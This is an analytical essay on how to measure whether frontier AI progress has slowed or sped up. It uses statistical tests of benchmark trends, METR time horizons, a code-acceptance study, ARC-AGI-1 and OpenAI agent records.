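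GPT-5.6 leads by 31 points on the filtered set. On the full set, its lead would be at most 29 points, even if it answered every removed question correctly. Eleven of the twelve models in a follow-up test scored between 52% and 79% on the removed questions. If GPT-5.6 scored in that range, its lead on the full set would be 13 to 22 points.

### Changing tests without breaking the series

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. It calls the tests a "moving battery" because the set that can separate the best models keeps changing. Joining such tests into one series takes preparation while the old test can still separate those models.

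The builders should first write down which ability the new test is meant to measure, and whether it replaces an old test or covers something else. They then run the same models on both. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on the old test and 5%, 12% and 27% on the new one. In log-odds, the scores are 0, 1 and 2 on the old test and −3, −2 and −1 on the new one, so the new test is harder by three units. A later model that scores 73% on the new test has log-odds of 1, which corresponds to 4 on the old scale, or 98%. The series can continue on the old scale even if errors in the old test's answer key make 98% impossible to reach.

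If two tests are known to have the same slope, one model that has taken both is enough to link them. Otherwise, linking them takes at least two such models of different ability, and a third gives a first check on the result. All of these models must score well away from the floor and the ceiling. In the data Ho and colleagues used, 20 of 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's time horizons, too few to study how the two were related.

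If the models don't fall near a line, the new test probably measures a different ability, and joining the two tests would be misleading. Ho and colleagues found that their combined capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. The individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

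A test of a new ability needs its own series of scores, which evaluators can extend back in time by running older models on the test. OpenAI did this when it ran GPT-4o on GDPval more than a year after the model's release.

It also helps to keep a random sample of tasks from before any screening and report its score separately. Easy tasks show what the screening removed and whether newer models have lost an ability. Test designers can add harder tasks and keep the easy ones. Epoch AI, for example, sorts competition mathematics problems by difficulty. When GPT-5 had the best result on level 6, at 69%, several models scored above 95% on levels 2 to 5.

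### Choosing tests that a sceptic could accept

Someone who claims a plateau may reasonably object that some benchmark is always rising. If progress has stopped and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a significant rise through noise, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A real gain on one test may also come from training for that test alone.

Someone could just as easily argue for a plateau by choosing recent tests on which models still do poorly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) covers 52 benchmarks and finds 25 on which no model it examined had passed 80%. All but two of those 25 date from 2024 or 2025. Results on recent tests therefore include both the fastest gains and the most striking failures.

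Under a fair rule, both sides would agree on what the claim covers before they see the newest results. They would also draw tasks at random from a list that nobody compiled with models in mind, such as a register of what people do in each occupation, and fix the weight of each test. They would then run last year's best model and this year's on every task under the same conditions, and count every test whether scores rise or stay flat.

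GDPval comes fairly close to being a neutral test, because its builders chose occupations by economic weight and not by what models got wrong. But it leaves out physical work, and OpenAI published it with the first scores, so sceptics had no say in what it tested. It is a fairer test of models released since then, as long as their developers haven't trained on the 220 public tasks.

The rule also protects narrow claims. Better scores on computer use don't refute a claim that models have stopped improving at recalling facts. If someone claims a plateau in office work generally, and seven of ten tests chosen this way stay flat with plenty of room to rise, they are right about most of that work, even if scores on the other three rise steeply.

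## Testing statistically whether the rate of progress changed

Even a sound benchmark on which top scores are still well below the maximum yields only a few record scores a year, so a trend line can bend by chance. A statistical test estimates how often a bend that large would appear if the pace had stayed the same. The test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. If a study reports "no significant growth" without a power figure, models may have stopped improving, or the test may have been too weak to detect the improvement.

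### Why record scores are hard to test

Analysts often fit a line through the scores of models that set records. If progress stopped, no model would set another record, so the line would gain no new points and keep its old slope. Carrying the best score forward each day fixes this, but the repeated values aren't independent. Epoch AI found 17 record scores on the ECI between December 2021 and November 2025, which become about 1,440 daily values. Treating them as independent would make the standard error about nine times too small.

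Luck can delay the next record. Suppose a model with a true score of 150 gets 153 by chance, and a later model gets its true score of 152. The later model is better but sets no record, so the chart stays flat.

The errors in the models' estimated time horizons are also related, because the models take the same tests. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) puts its usual error at a factor of about two in each direction. The error is a bit smaller for comparisons between models, because their performance is correlated. But a flaw in the longest tasks mostly affects the newest models, so it can change the slope at the end of the trend line even if the rate of progress hasn't changed.

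Repeated runs of a model on the same task add less information than the same number of independent runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a model attempted the same task several times, the results all agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If the correlation between runs is ρ, n runs are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, six runs with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent runs.

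People also tend to choose the date of a supposed change after looking at the chart. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic used its own version of the ECI to estimate the acceleration that came with Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. According to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, other breakpoints gave factors as high as 4.3. The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR later estimated a larger acceleration at Anthropic than the company had, and Globaia attributes the difference mainly to newer, unreleased models in METR's data.

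### The break in the ECI in April 2024

Epoch AI searched for the date of the change instead of choosing it by eye. For each of 5,000 possible dates, it fitted two straight lines to the 17 record scores, requiring the lines to meet on that date. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them with two measures that penalise extra parameters, AIC and BIC. Lower values are better. For n points, k parameters and a sum of squared errors RSS,

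AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

and BIC replaces 2k with k ln(n), a heavier penalty here. The break lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The AIC figures imply that the typical error fell from 3.7 ECI points to 2.9. When Epoch AI resampled the record scores 2,000 times, the version with a break won 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the measures probably overstate the evidence. They count the break date as one ordinary parameter, even though searching over 5,000 dates creates many chances of finding a bend that is only noise. A stricter check would simulate many series with the same dates and noise but no break, run the same search on each, and count how often the fit improves as much as it did on the real data.

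The date is much less certain, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The whole date interval falls before the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, which might seem to rule them out as the cause.

When a model requires the trend lines before and after a change to meet, the point where they meet may not be the date of the change. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. In September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at about 132.6. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A sudden jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth can therefore look like a gradual change that began seven months earlier.

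One record may also have had the wrong date. The data for the April estimate list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.32 in May 2024, but the later table gives the May version 127.17 and the September version 132.69, so the record probably belongs to September. Dating such a high score too early could have moved the estimated break earlier. Ho and colleagues also caution that real accelerations may be gradual, in which case no single date would be correct.

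### Eight curves on four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It ran this comparison on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML V2. The mathematics index combined results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, AIME practice problems and MathArena.

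Because the choice of models can change a trend, Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used daily values and carried the latest record forward. The fourth also used daily values but drew a straight line between records, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

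It then fitted eight curves to each version, with t as time in years and y as the score:

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for reasoning models | Can jump and change pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | Can change pace once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
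| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | a + b × exp(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to past growth |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves using an expanding window, which means fitting each curve to the earlier scores, testing its predictions against later ones, then adding data and repeating. Suppose quarterly scores are 100, 104, 108 and 112. A straight line fitted to them predicts 116 and 120 for the next two quarters. If the actual scores are 119 and 126, the line misses by 3 and 6 points, a root mean square error of 4.7. The evaluator then adds the 119 to the data, refits the line and predicts the following two quarters. An overly flexible curve predicts badly because it follows chance movements in the old data that don't continue.

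Epoch AI calculated errors for the next score and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to use the six-month errors as its main result, so it couldn't pick whichever period gave the most striking answer.

The reasoning split performed best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The conclusion held across all four ways of preparing the data. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also did well, so the study couldn't determine the exact growth rate or whether the pace was still increasing.

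Epoch AI also checked whether the winning curve depended on a few scores. It dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and kept every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as a rough measure of which curves were close, not a formal significance test.

The expanding window doesn't remove all hindsight. By 2026, researchers knew that reasoning models had performed well, so fitting them a separate line was an obvious choice. The split also coincided with other changes, including more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. The study shows that progress on these measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived, but it can't separate the effect of those models from the effects of the other changes.

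A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. The benchmark gives models few attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break in the trend.

The general formula for the standard error of a slope shows why a short early period is such a problem:

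SE(slope) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here s is the typical scatter of scores around the line, tᵢ is each model's date and t̄ is the average date. Suppose s is 2 points and a new record appears every three months. Five records over one year give a slope with a standard error of 2.5 points a year. Nine records over two years reduce it to 1.0. With only one year of earlier data, a true change from 6 to 10 points a year could easily go unnoticed.

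Anyone who reuses this method to look for a plateau should also add curves that level off. Five of Epoch AI's eight curves can only bend upwards, and a single line can't bend at all, so a gradual slowdown could appear only as a less steep second line.

### Several shapes fit METR's time horizons

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 report gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since GPT-2, the same as with the older tasks. That average doesn't show whether the pace changed, because steady growth can produce it and so can slow growth followed by fast growth.

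Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's task results with a Bayesian form of item response theory. A straight line on the logarithmic scale, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off all fit equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The 95% interval for when horizons reach 125 years of human work runs from June 2031 to October 2033 under the straight line, and from July 2028 to March 2032 under the quadratic. A good fit to past horizons is therefore equally weak evidence for or against a coming plateau.

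*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to METR's time horizons. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025. The paper doesn't claim that a plateau has begun, and it says that the data alone can't rule out continued exponential growth.

The fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves, not in their logarithms. A 10% error is 30 minutes on a five-hour horizon and half a minute on a five-minute one, so the squared error is 3,600 times as large for the longer horizon. The few models with the longest horizons therefore largely determine the curve.

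A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR first estimated a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two months after the inflection date. A curve that passed near that value would level off below five hours, but METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A longer series can rule out particular plateaus but not all of them, because someone could still fit a new sigmoid with a later inflection point.

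Nguyen and Fithian found another reason why a bend in time horizons can mislead. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a model needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons could therefore rise quickly up to 30 minutes and then slow down, even if ability grew at a constant rate.

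METR's published chart may be less affected than this suggests, because its method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, which smooths over the flat range. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' ability almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). A change of slope on METR's chart is therefore reasonable evidence about ability on these tasks, even where the horizon in minutes is wrong.

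### Would maintainers accept the code?

The opposite claim, that models had stopped improving, came from a much smaller dataset. In its merge study, METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. METR counted a task as solved only if the code passed the automatic tests and the maintainer would have accepted it.

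Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% rate scored 50%.

On this adjusted scale, maintainers' acceptance was 24.2 points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). That gap is about nine standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Acceptance also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5), but this difference is only 1.7 standard errors, and METR calls it weak evidence.

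Other reasonable choices change the growth result considerably:

| Analysis | How much more slowly acceptance grew, in points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without dividing by 0.68 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led on release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx tasks | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest tasks | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| scikit-learn tasks | −12.1 | 10.0 |

On scikit-learn, acceptance grew faster than the automated score. The difference between that project and Sphinx is 2.7 standard errors, so the result may depend a lot on which projects METR included. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty.

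METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. But the interval for the difference in doubling times ran from −158 months to +2 months, which is too wide to show whether the two horizons grew at different rates.

### The claim that models had stopped improving

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* used only the five acceptance rates in METR's chart. It tested three curves by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each curve to the other four models' rates and predicting the missing rate.

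| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step up in late 2024, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The constant had the smallest error, and the post concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

That conclusion needs a test that would probably have found an improvement if there had been one. The four later models came out between 24 February and 29 September 2025. If a model's true acceptance rate is 25%, before dividing by 0.68, 95 tasks give a standard error of

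√(0.25 × 0.75 / 95) = 0.044

or 4.4 points. For these four release dates, the square root in the slope formula is 0.45, so the yearly slope has a standard error of about 10 points. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level has 80% power only for a true slope of 2.8 standard errors or more. Acceptance would therefore have had to grow by about 28 points a year, more than doubling within a year, for the test to be likely to find it.

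METR's overall growth differences, 9.6 with the adjustment and 15.5 without it, imply that unadjusted acceptance grew by about 12.5 points a year across all five models. If that was the true rate in 2025, the test on the four later models would have failed to detect the growth about three times in four. Even an estimate of zero would have been compatible with growth of up to 19 points a year.

In order of release, the four later models produced 51, 60, 61 and 63 code changes that passed the automatic tests. That is a rise of about 20 points a year, but with only 95 tasks it is less than two standard errors from zero. By the same standard, there would be no clear evidence that the automated score had risen either.

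This calculation overstates the standard error by ignoring that all five models attempted the same tasks. If the models' results have a correlation of r, the standard error should be multiplied by √(1 − r). With an r of 0.5, it falls from 10 to 7 points a year, and the test can reliably detect growth of about 20 points a year.

Differences between the models, by contrast, reduce the test's power. GPT-5 came from another company and was weaker than the Anthropic models at code quality, so its score could fall far from any trend even if METR had tested it on thousands of tasks. If such differences add 5 points of scatter to the original 4.4, growth would have to be about 42 points a year for the test to reach 80% power.

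### Why a constant can win when models are improving

A curve with the wrong shape can still predict better than another curve. A constant misses the growth, but fitting it only requires estimating an average. Fitting a line also requires estimating a slope, and with so few points that estimate can be far from the true slope.

The problem is worst when the test leaves out the oldest model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other four span seven months, and the test has to extend their line back another eight months. Even if the true trend is a straight line, sampling noise alone would make the prediction miss by about 11 points.

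Averaged over all five models, the expected squared error of the line is about 2.4 times the noise variance. For the constant, it is 1.25 times the noise variance plus an error that grows with the true slope. With 4.4 points of noise, the constant predicts better on average when true growth is below about 8 points a year. If differences between models raise the noise to 7 points, that threshold rises to about 13 points a year. The actual test had only five predictions, so the 1.4-point difference in the typical miss could be due to chance.

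Some readers who replied to the post also objected that the five models mixed different sizes and two companies, and that acceptance improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 if GPT-5 was left out. They describe the problem fairly, but dropping the one disappointing model after seeing its result would bias the analysis. It would also barely increase statistical power, because the standard error of the slope would still be above 10 points a year.

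Others objected that the newest model in the study was months old, and that they had noticed a large improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The post acknowledged such reports but said that nobody had measured newer models' acceptance rates as carefully. Users' impressions also reflect improvements in the harness, and some users had noticed little change in code quality since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

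A more useful objection was that acceptance is scored all-or-nothing, which can hide improvement. In METR's results, for example, Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures passed the automatic tests and were rejected only for code quality.

The post was right that METR's data show no clear rise in acceptance during 2025. But they don't show that it stopped rising either.

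### Deciding the test in advance

A test of whether progress has slowed should begin with the size of slowdown that would matter, such as the claimed halving of the ECI's growth from 14 to 7 points a year since June 2026. Before new scores arrive, the testers should write down that size, how they will treat ties and missing results, and when they will judge the outcome. If they instead check ten times as the data accumulate, and stop at the first result that passes a 5% test, they will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

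Claude Fable 5's score of 162.48 has a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76, so its standard error is about 2 points. If the best model at the end of the test has the same error, and the two errors are independent, the gain has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The test's power to detect a halved growth rate is then about 24% after six months, 71% after a year and 96% after 18 months, so a verdict at six months would be of little use.

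The trend estimate should also account for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI recalculates the index 500 times from resampled data, each time fitting a new line and adding the models' usual scatter around it. For a record-setting model released on 8 October 2026, this gives a 90% interval from 163.2 to 172.4. That range equals about eight months of growth, so a single record near the lower end wouldn't establish a slowdown.

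The result can then be one of three verdicts. These examples assume a year of data, treat the earlier rate of 14 as exact and use 95% intervals:

| Gain over the year | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −0.5 to 10.5 | Growth has slowed |
| 10 points | 4.5 to 15.5 | Cannot tell |
| 14 points | 8.5 to 19.5 | Growth has not halved |

More precise data might give an interval of 8 to 13 points, which would mean that growth had slowed, but by less than half.

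A result of "cannot tell" is worth publishing because it shows how much more data is needed to answer the question. To detect growth of 12.5 points a year with 80% power, METR's comparison of the four later models would have needed about 470 tasks instead of 95. With 95 tasks, it would have needed four models spread over almost 16 months instead of seven.

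## Slowdowns that survived better measurement

Better measurement can also reveal a slowdown. In three older research fields, papers reported improvements for years, but controlled comparisons later showed that the methods had hardly improved.

### Gains that shrank against stronger baselines

Text retrieval is the task of ranking documents by how well they answer a query. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated the results in a large number of research papers from 1998 to 2008. Many claimed significant improvements over a baseline, an older system used for comparison. Because the papers used shared test collections from TREC, a series of evaluations run by NIST, their scores could be compared across years. Scores on the collections for ad hoc search, where systems answer new queries over a fixed set of documents, had not improved overall in ten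 years.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) points out that most researchers report only their own experiments, so a lack of overall improvement can go unnoticed. Suppose ten papers each report a 5% improvement. If each improves on the previous paper's system, a score of 30 rises to 49. If all ten improvements are measured against the same old system, the best score is only 31.5, and careful tuning might have raised the old system's score that far too.

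The published scores can't show why retrieval stalled. People often disagree about which documents are relevant, so the systems may have been closer to the noise ceiling than their scores suggest.

In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined neural recommendation methods published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, all of which claimed substantial progress. They compared the 12 they could reproduce with a consistent set of simple baselines, such as recommending what the users with the most similar histories chose. Simple methods could beat 11 of the 12.

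That count slightly favours the baselines, since a neural method counts as beaten if it loses to any one of several simple methods. The stronger result is that no complex neural method was consistently better than existing learning-based techniques such as linear models. A ceiling on test scores can't explain this, because the simple methods scored higher on the same tests.

*Metric learning* trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) examined papers that claimed large advances, often more than double the accuracy of much older methods. Researchers had often given the new method a stronger network than the older ones, and had chosen its settings using test scores. Choosing settings this way favors methods that scored well by luck, as does picking the best private variant on Chatbot Arena. Once every method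 had the same network and settings tuned on separate data, the improvement over the years was marginal.

Anyone who had added up the published gains would have missed all three slowdowns. But each result covers one task over a limited period. Image classifiers improved greatly over some of the same years, and most of that progress held up on new images.

### ARC-AGI-1 before and after o3

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4o took about 120 times as much training compute as GPT-3, although the GPT-4o figure is inferred from benchmark scores.

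In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC Prize puzzles. A straight line through the two earlier scores would have taken more than 50 years to reach that level, but the o3 preview reached it about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

The flat line did support the narrow claim that making pretrained models larger had not taught them to solve these puzzles. Faulty puzzles don't explain the failure, because a basic program that tries huge numbers of possible rules had solved up to half of them years earlier, and by late 2024 an ensemble of small Kaggle competition entries could score 81% on the private set. These results also show that AI as a whole was not stuck at 5%, even before o3.

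The line was weaker evidence that pretrained models had stopped improving, because their scores were so close to zero. Epoch AI's current version of the ECI gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. With those values, a model with an ECI of 126 should score about 2% and one with an ECI of 130 about 4%, so four points of general progress would hardly show. Meanwhile, the time horizon had grown from nine seconds for GPT-3 to about nine minutes for GPT-4o.

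The same curve suggests that pretrained models' scores might eventually have risen without a new approach. At 6 ECI points a year, the usual rate for non-reasoning models, a model that started at 130 would reach an expected score of 50% in about two and a half years. That projection is uncertain because it assumes that reasoning and non-reasoning models with the same ECI do equally well on the puzzles.

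ARC Prize disagrees, and argues that putting more compute into GPT-4 could not have produced o3's result. In its view, earlier models retrieve procedures they have memorised, while o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning as it works. It calls this account of o3 speculation because OpenAI had not published how the model works.

o3's training makes the size of the jump harder to interpret. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training puzzles. That isn't contamination, because those puzzles exist for practice and the test uses others. But GPT-4o may not have had the same practice, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without it. The 71-point difference between the two models therefore combines reasoning ability, practice and extra computation for each answer.

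The published results give a rough idea of how much extra computation helped. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, a gain of 0.8 in log-odds. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 with six attempts was 4.1. But even with six attempts, o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, so this result doesn't show how it would have done with a short answer.

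The reported price of that computation has changed over time. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gives $6,677 for the six-attempt run on 400 public puzzles, or $17 each. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772 for that run, or $167 each. According to the table's notes, ARC Prize repriced the results twice, and the larger figure still seems to use the first revision. At the latest price of $80 per million tokens, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. People solved the puzzles for about $5 each. o3's result would therefore have refuted a claim that AI could not solve the puzzles, but not a claim that it could not match people at the same price.

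OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the model ARC Prize had tested, so a chart of released models should not include the 75.7% score. A forecaster could have made the same mistake with ARC-AGI-3, where the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months.

### The slow stretch on the ECI

GPT-4 scored 125.80 on the ECI in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.00 in June 2024. That is 3.3 points a year, compared with 14 to 15 later.

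The exact rate depends heavily on which models mark the beginning and end. The rates below use Epoch AI's data from its study of the 2024 acceleration:

| First model | Last model | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
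| GPT-4, March 2023 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 10.6 | 7.1 |

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored almost 4 points lower than the March version, and using the June score more than doubles the rate. A chart of record scores would use the March version. But if the two versions were about equally capable, the March score is probably too high or the June score too low. The last row includes the jump that came with the first reasoning models. All four rates are still well below 14.

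The slow stretch is still slower after accounting for the uncertainty in GPT-4's score. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130, so GPT-4's interval captures the uncertainty in the gap between the two models. In the data above, GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 114.60 to 132.66, which gives a rate between −2 and 12 points a year. The top of that range is below 13, where the interval for the faster rate after April 2024 begins. In the later edition of the index, GPT-4's interval is narrower, and the rate is between about 0 and 7 points a year.

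Whether progress had slowed compared with the years before is much less clear. The index rose by 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the next 15 months look like a slowdown. But if GPT-4's true score was 3 points lower, which is well within its interval, progress would have sped up from about 4 points a year to almost 6. Overrating a single model overstates progress before its release and understates progress afterwards.

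METR's time horizons provide a partly separate check. On its original task suite, the 50% horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling about every 8.5 months. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, it doubled every five months or less. The estimates for individual models are uncertain, but the growth rate changed in the same direction as in the ECI.

The two measures disagree about how slow the stretch was. A doubling of the horizon corresponds roughly to 5 ECI points, so METR's horizons grew by the equivalent of about 7 points a year. That is twice the rate on the index and close to the usual pace of non-reasoning models. The evidence therefore supports slower growth than in the period that followed, but it doesn't establish that progress had nearly stopped. Epoch AI also found slower growth before the later period on three of its four measures (WeirdML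 V2 was the exception).

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

The newest case comes from everyday work instead of a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged the sessions in a random 2% sample of conversations, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The success-rate chart leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

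OpenAI concludes that success rates "generally increased" across several of these groups. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, looks at tasks that agents finished without human help. They did so on 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and he estimates that their success rate over the seven months was 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period, which suggests little had changed.

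Both readings can be right, because success with help can rise while success without help stays the same. A researcher who corrects an agent halfway can turn a failure into a success, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one such intervention.

July's resemblance to the average is also a weak test. An even average over January to July roughly describes April, three months before July. If the horizon doubled every four months, an average of 15 minutes would imply about 25 minutes for July. But OpenAI's researchers were using agents more and more, so a random sample would include more sessions from the later months. If the number of sessions doubled every two months, the average would describe late May, and the expected figure for July would be only about 20 minutes. On a chart with a few broad groups of task lengths, 20 minutes could easily look like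 15.

Researchers also changed what they asked for. OpenAI says that they increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In this invented example, agents improve by ten points on both kinds of task within one group:

| | Routine tasks | Open-ended tasks | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 75% success, 80% of tasks | 35% success, 20% of tasks | 67% |
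| July | 85% success, 50% of tasks | 45% success, 50% of tasks | 65% |

The group's success rate falls by two points because half of its tasks are now the harder ones. The error can also inflate the success rate, if researchers learn which tasks agents handle well and stop giving them the others.

OpenAI's data are stronger evidence about how capable agents are than about how fast they are improving. The data show that agents often needed help with ordinary research work, and an outside test agrees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organisation's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

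*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises part of Naam's case as the claim that AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating. That claim would fit steady growth as well as a plateau. The paper contrasts his view with METR's finding, based on data outsiders can't see, that progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025. OpenAI could test for growth by giving January's tasks to both its January and July models, without human help.

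### What the surviving slowdowns share

The slowdowns that held up are all narrow, each concerning ad hoc retrieval on TREC collections, a set of neural recommenders, or pretrained models on one kind of puzzle. A narrow claim is easier to test because it determines what a fair baseline is. Running old and new methods on the same test could settle the question in the recommender study, but OpenAI's record has no results from old models on the new tasks.

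Other methods scored higher in the recommender tests and on ARC-AGI-1, so a ceiling on scores did not cause those slowdowns either. However, pretrained models scored so close to zero on ARC-AGI-1 that small improvements would not have shown.

Agreement between measures is the strongest evidence of a slowdown when their errors are independent. Suppose two measures each go flat in 80% of real slowdowns and in 20% of cases without one. A flat line on one multiplies the odds of a slowdown by 4, and flat lines on both multiply them by 16 if the errors are independent. If the second measure repeats the first one's errors, the factor stays at 4. The ECI and METR's horizons fall between these two cases, because they use different tasks but many of the same models.
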